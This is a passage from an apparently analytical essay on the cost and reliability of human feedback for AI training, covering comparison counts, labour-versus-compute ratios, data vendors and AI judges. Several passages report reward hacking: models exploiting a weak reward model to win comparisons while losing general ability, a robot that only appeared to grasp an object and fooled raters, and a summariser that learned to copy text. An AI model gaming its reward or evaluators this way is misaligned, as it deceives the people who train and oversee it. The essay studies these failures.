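| Atari, 2017 estimate | 5,000 | 3.6 seconds | 5 hours | $155 |
| Atari, full schedule in 2018 | 6,800 | 4.8 seconds | 9 hours | $280 |
| Text summaries | 100,000 | 5 minutes | 8,300 hours | $258,000 |

The number of comparisons grew 20-fold from the 2017 Atari estimate to the summaries, and the time for each grew 83-fold, so the total human time grew by a factor of almost 1,700. Most of the increase came from the time it takes to read and judge a text, which the number of comparisons does not measure.

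If a comparison of summaries took one minute instead of the assumed five, the total would still be about 1,700 hours. Gleave and Irving also note that models do tolerably well with a tenth of the data, which would take about five months to collect at five minutes per comparison.

At this scale, the 2017 argument about diminishing returns no longer applies to human work. Halving the number of comparisons would save two years of work, compared with two and a half hours on Atari. The failure of chosen questions to beat random ones was therefore more disappointing on summaries than on Atari.

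### What human data costs beside computing now

In 2017, labour cost about 1.4 times as much as computing. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimate a ratio of 3.1 for leading language models in 2024. They divided the combined revenue of the main data-labelling companies by the computing cost of the final training runs of models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1.

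This ratio probably overstates human data's share of the cost. The revenue includes everything the labelling companies sold that year, while the computing cost leaves out experiments, failed runs and building data centres. Zhu and Kang state that they counted only the marginal cost of computing, but a developer planning its whole budget would also have to consider these other costs.

Zhu and Kang also examine two individual models. Training MiniMax-M1 with reinforcement learning took about $500,000 of computing and 140,000 examples. If people had produced the examples at $100 each, the data would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. For SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, they estimate $60,000 for 600 examples and $360 for computing, which makes the data 167 times as expensive as the computing.

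Both results assume a price of $100 per example. Zhu and Kang point out that the data would still cost more than the computing at $10 per example. But for MiniMax-M1, the two costs would be equal at about $3.60 per example, and a five-minute judgment at $31 an hour costs $2.60. Human data costs much more than computing if each example takes an expert an hour or more, but may not if it takes an ordinary rater a few minutes.

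By 2026, much of the paid work was the expensive kind. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes a project in which several hundred people wrote questions a user might ask a chatbot, each with an ideal answer and detailed criteria for judging answers. Each task took several hours. The criteria have some of the advantages of a reward model, because a person writes them once and a developer can use them to grade many answers. They also resemble the feedback in ordinary language that Leike and colleagues had hoped for.

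Prices have risen with the time per task. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that some records of user behavior sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan each, or about $150 to $440, and that a record of a complete office task can cost around 10,000 yuan. The 2017 team paid less than a cent per comparison, although a record of someone's work contains far more information than one key press.

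Total spending is also large. Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 percent of it from companies that build AI models. If two thirds of its revenue went to contractors at the average rate of $111 an hour, Mercor paid for about 3.7 million hours of work. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. These totals don't separate comparisons from other kinds of human data, so we can't tell from them whether developers now spend more or less on comparisons alone.

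虎嗅网 reports that developers now calculate the return on the data they buy, run ablations to see what it contributed, and have stopped buying from some suppliers whose data turned out to be a mess. Label efficiency, treated as nearly solved in the 2017 footnote, is again worth a lot of money.

### AI models as raters

If an AI model answers the comparisons, there are no wages to pay, only the cost of running the model. But unlike the simulated raters of 2017, whose answers were calculated from the true score, an AI judge has only learned to imitate good judgment and can be wrong in ways that nobody has noticed.

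Oh and colleagues deliberately included their weakest judge, a reward model built on a small language model called DeBERTa. Some of the models that lost general ability under it beat their earlier versions more than 90 percent of the time when scored by the same judge. With Skywork-Reward-V2, a stronger judge, one of the models won only 50 to 60 percent of the time. The higher win rate was therefore a sign that the weaker judge was easier to exploit.

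If an AI judge answers the comparisons, people still have to check the judge. Oh and colleagues could detect the damage easily because standard tests of general ability already existed. A developer who wants to know whether a model gives good medical advice would need to pay doctors to check a sample of the judge's answers. But checking a sample takes much less time than answering every comparison, so a reliable AI judge could save most of the human work.

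Automatic tests avoid judgment by a person or a model during training, but people still have to verify the tests. 虎嗅网 mentions SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems on which tests decide whether a solution is correct. OpenAI stopped using it after an examination of 138 of the problems found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. Some researchers nevertheless expect that simulated software environments, in which an agent can see whether it has completed a task, will replace human feedback in some areas. In July 2026, Mercor bought a company that designs such environments.

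### When the rater can't tell

All these calculations assume that each answer is useful. When OpenAI's robot only appeared to grasp an object, each comparison in which a person preferred this trick cost as much as any other, but trained the reward model to score the trick more highly.

Suppose such a clip fools 60 percent of raters. A majority vote of five people is then wrong 68 percent of the time, and a majority vote of 101 people is wrong about 98 percent of the time. Extra answers correct mistakes only if most people judge the clip correctly. Making the clips easier to judge, as OpenAI did with its depth lines, adds no cost per comparison.

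The summaries from Ziegler and colleagues' model had a similar problem. After training on 60,000 choices, the model mainly copied, reproducing whole sentences from the source 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent for news articles. The hired raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96 percent of the time for Reddit and 84 percent for news. They liked the first three sentences of the text even better than the ones the model chose.

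Copying had an advantage in accuracy. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries of each kind and found that 26 and 29 were accurate, compared with 6 in both cases for the original model. The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. Still, the researchers doubt that accuracy explains such a strong preference over summaries written by people. They suspect that some raters mainly checked whether a summary was copied, because this let them work quickly.

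More comparisons did not clearly help. Raters preferred the model trained with 60,000 choices to the one trained with 30,000 40 percent of the time on Reddit posts and 62 percent of the time on news. On four-way choices between Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with each other about 60 percent of the time but with the hired raters 46 percent of the time. Guessing would give 25 percent. Some of the difference between what the researchers wanted and what the model learned was therefore already in the raters' answers.

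Pressure to work faster can make this worse. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a contractor for a leading AI developer describes how the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that took longer. This is one person's account, and the article includes no measurements of quality. But a rater who loses pay for careful reading has a strong reason to look for quick checks like the ones Ziegler and colleagues suspected. Each answer would then cost less, but it might also be less useful.
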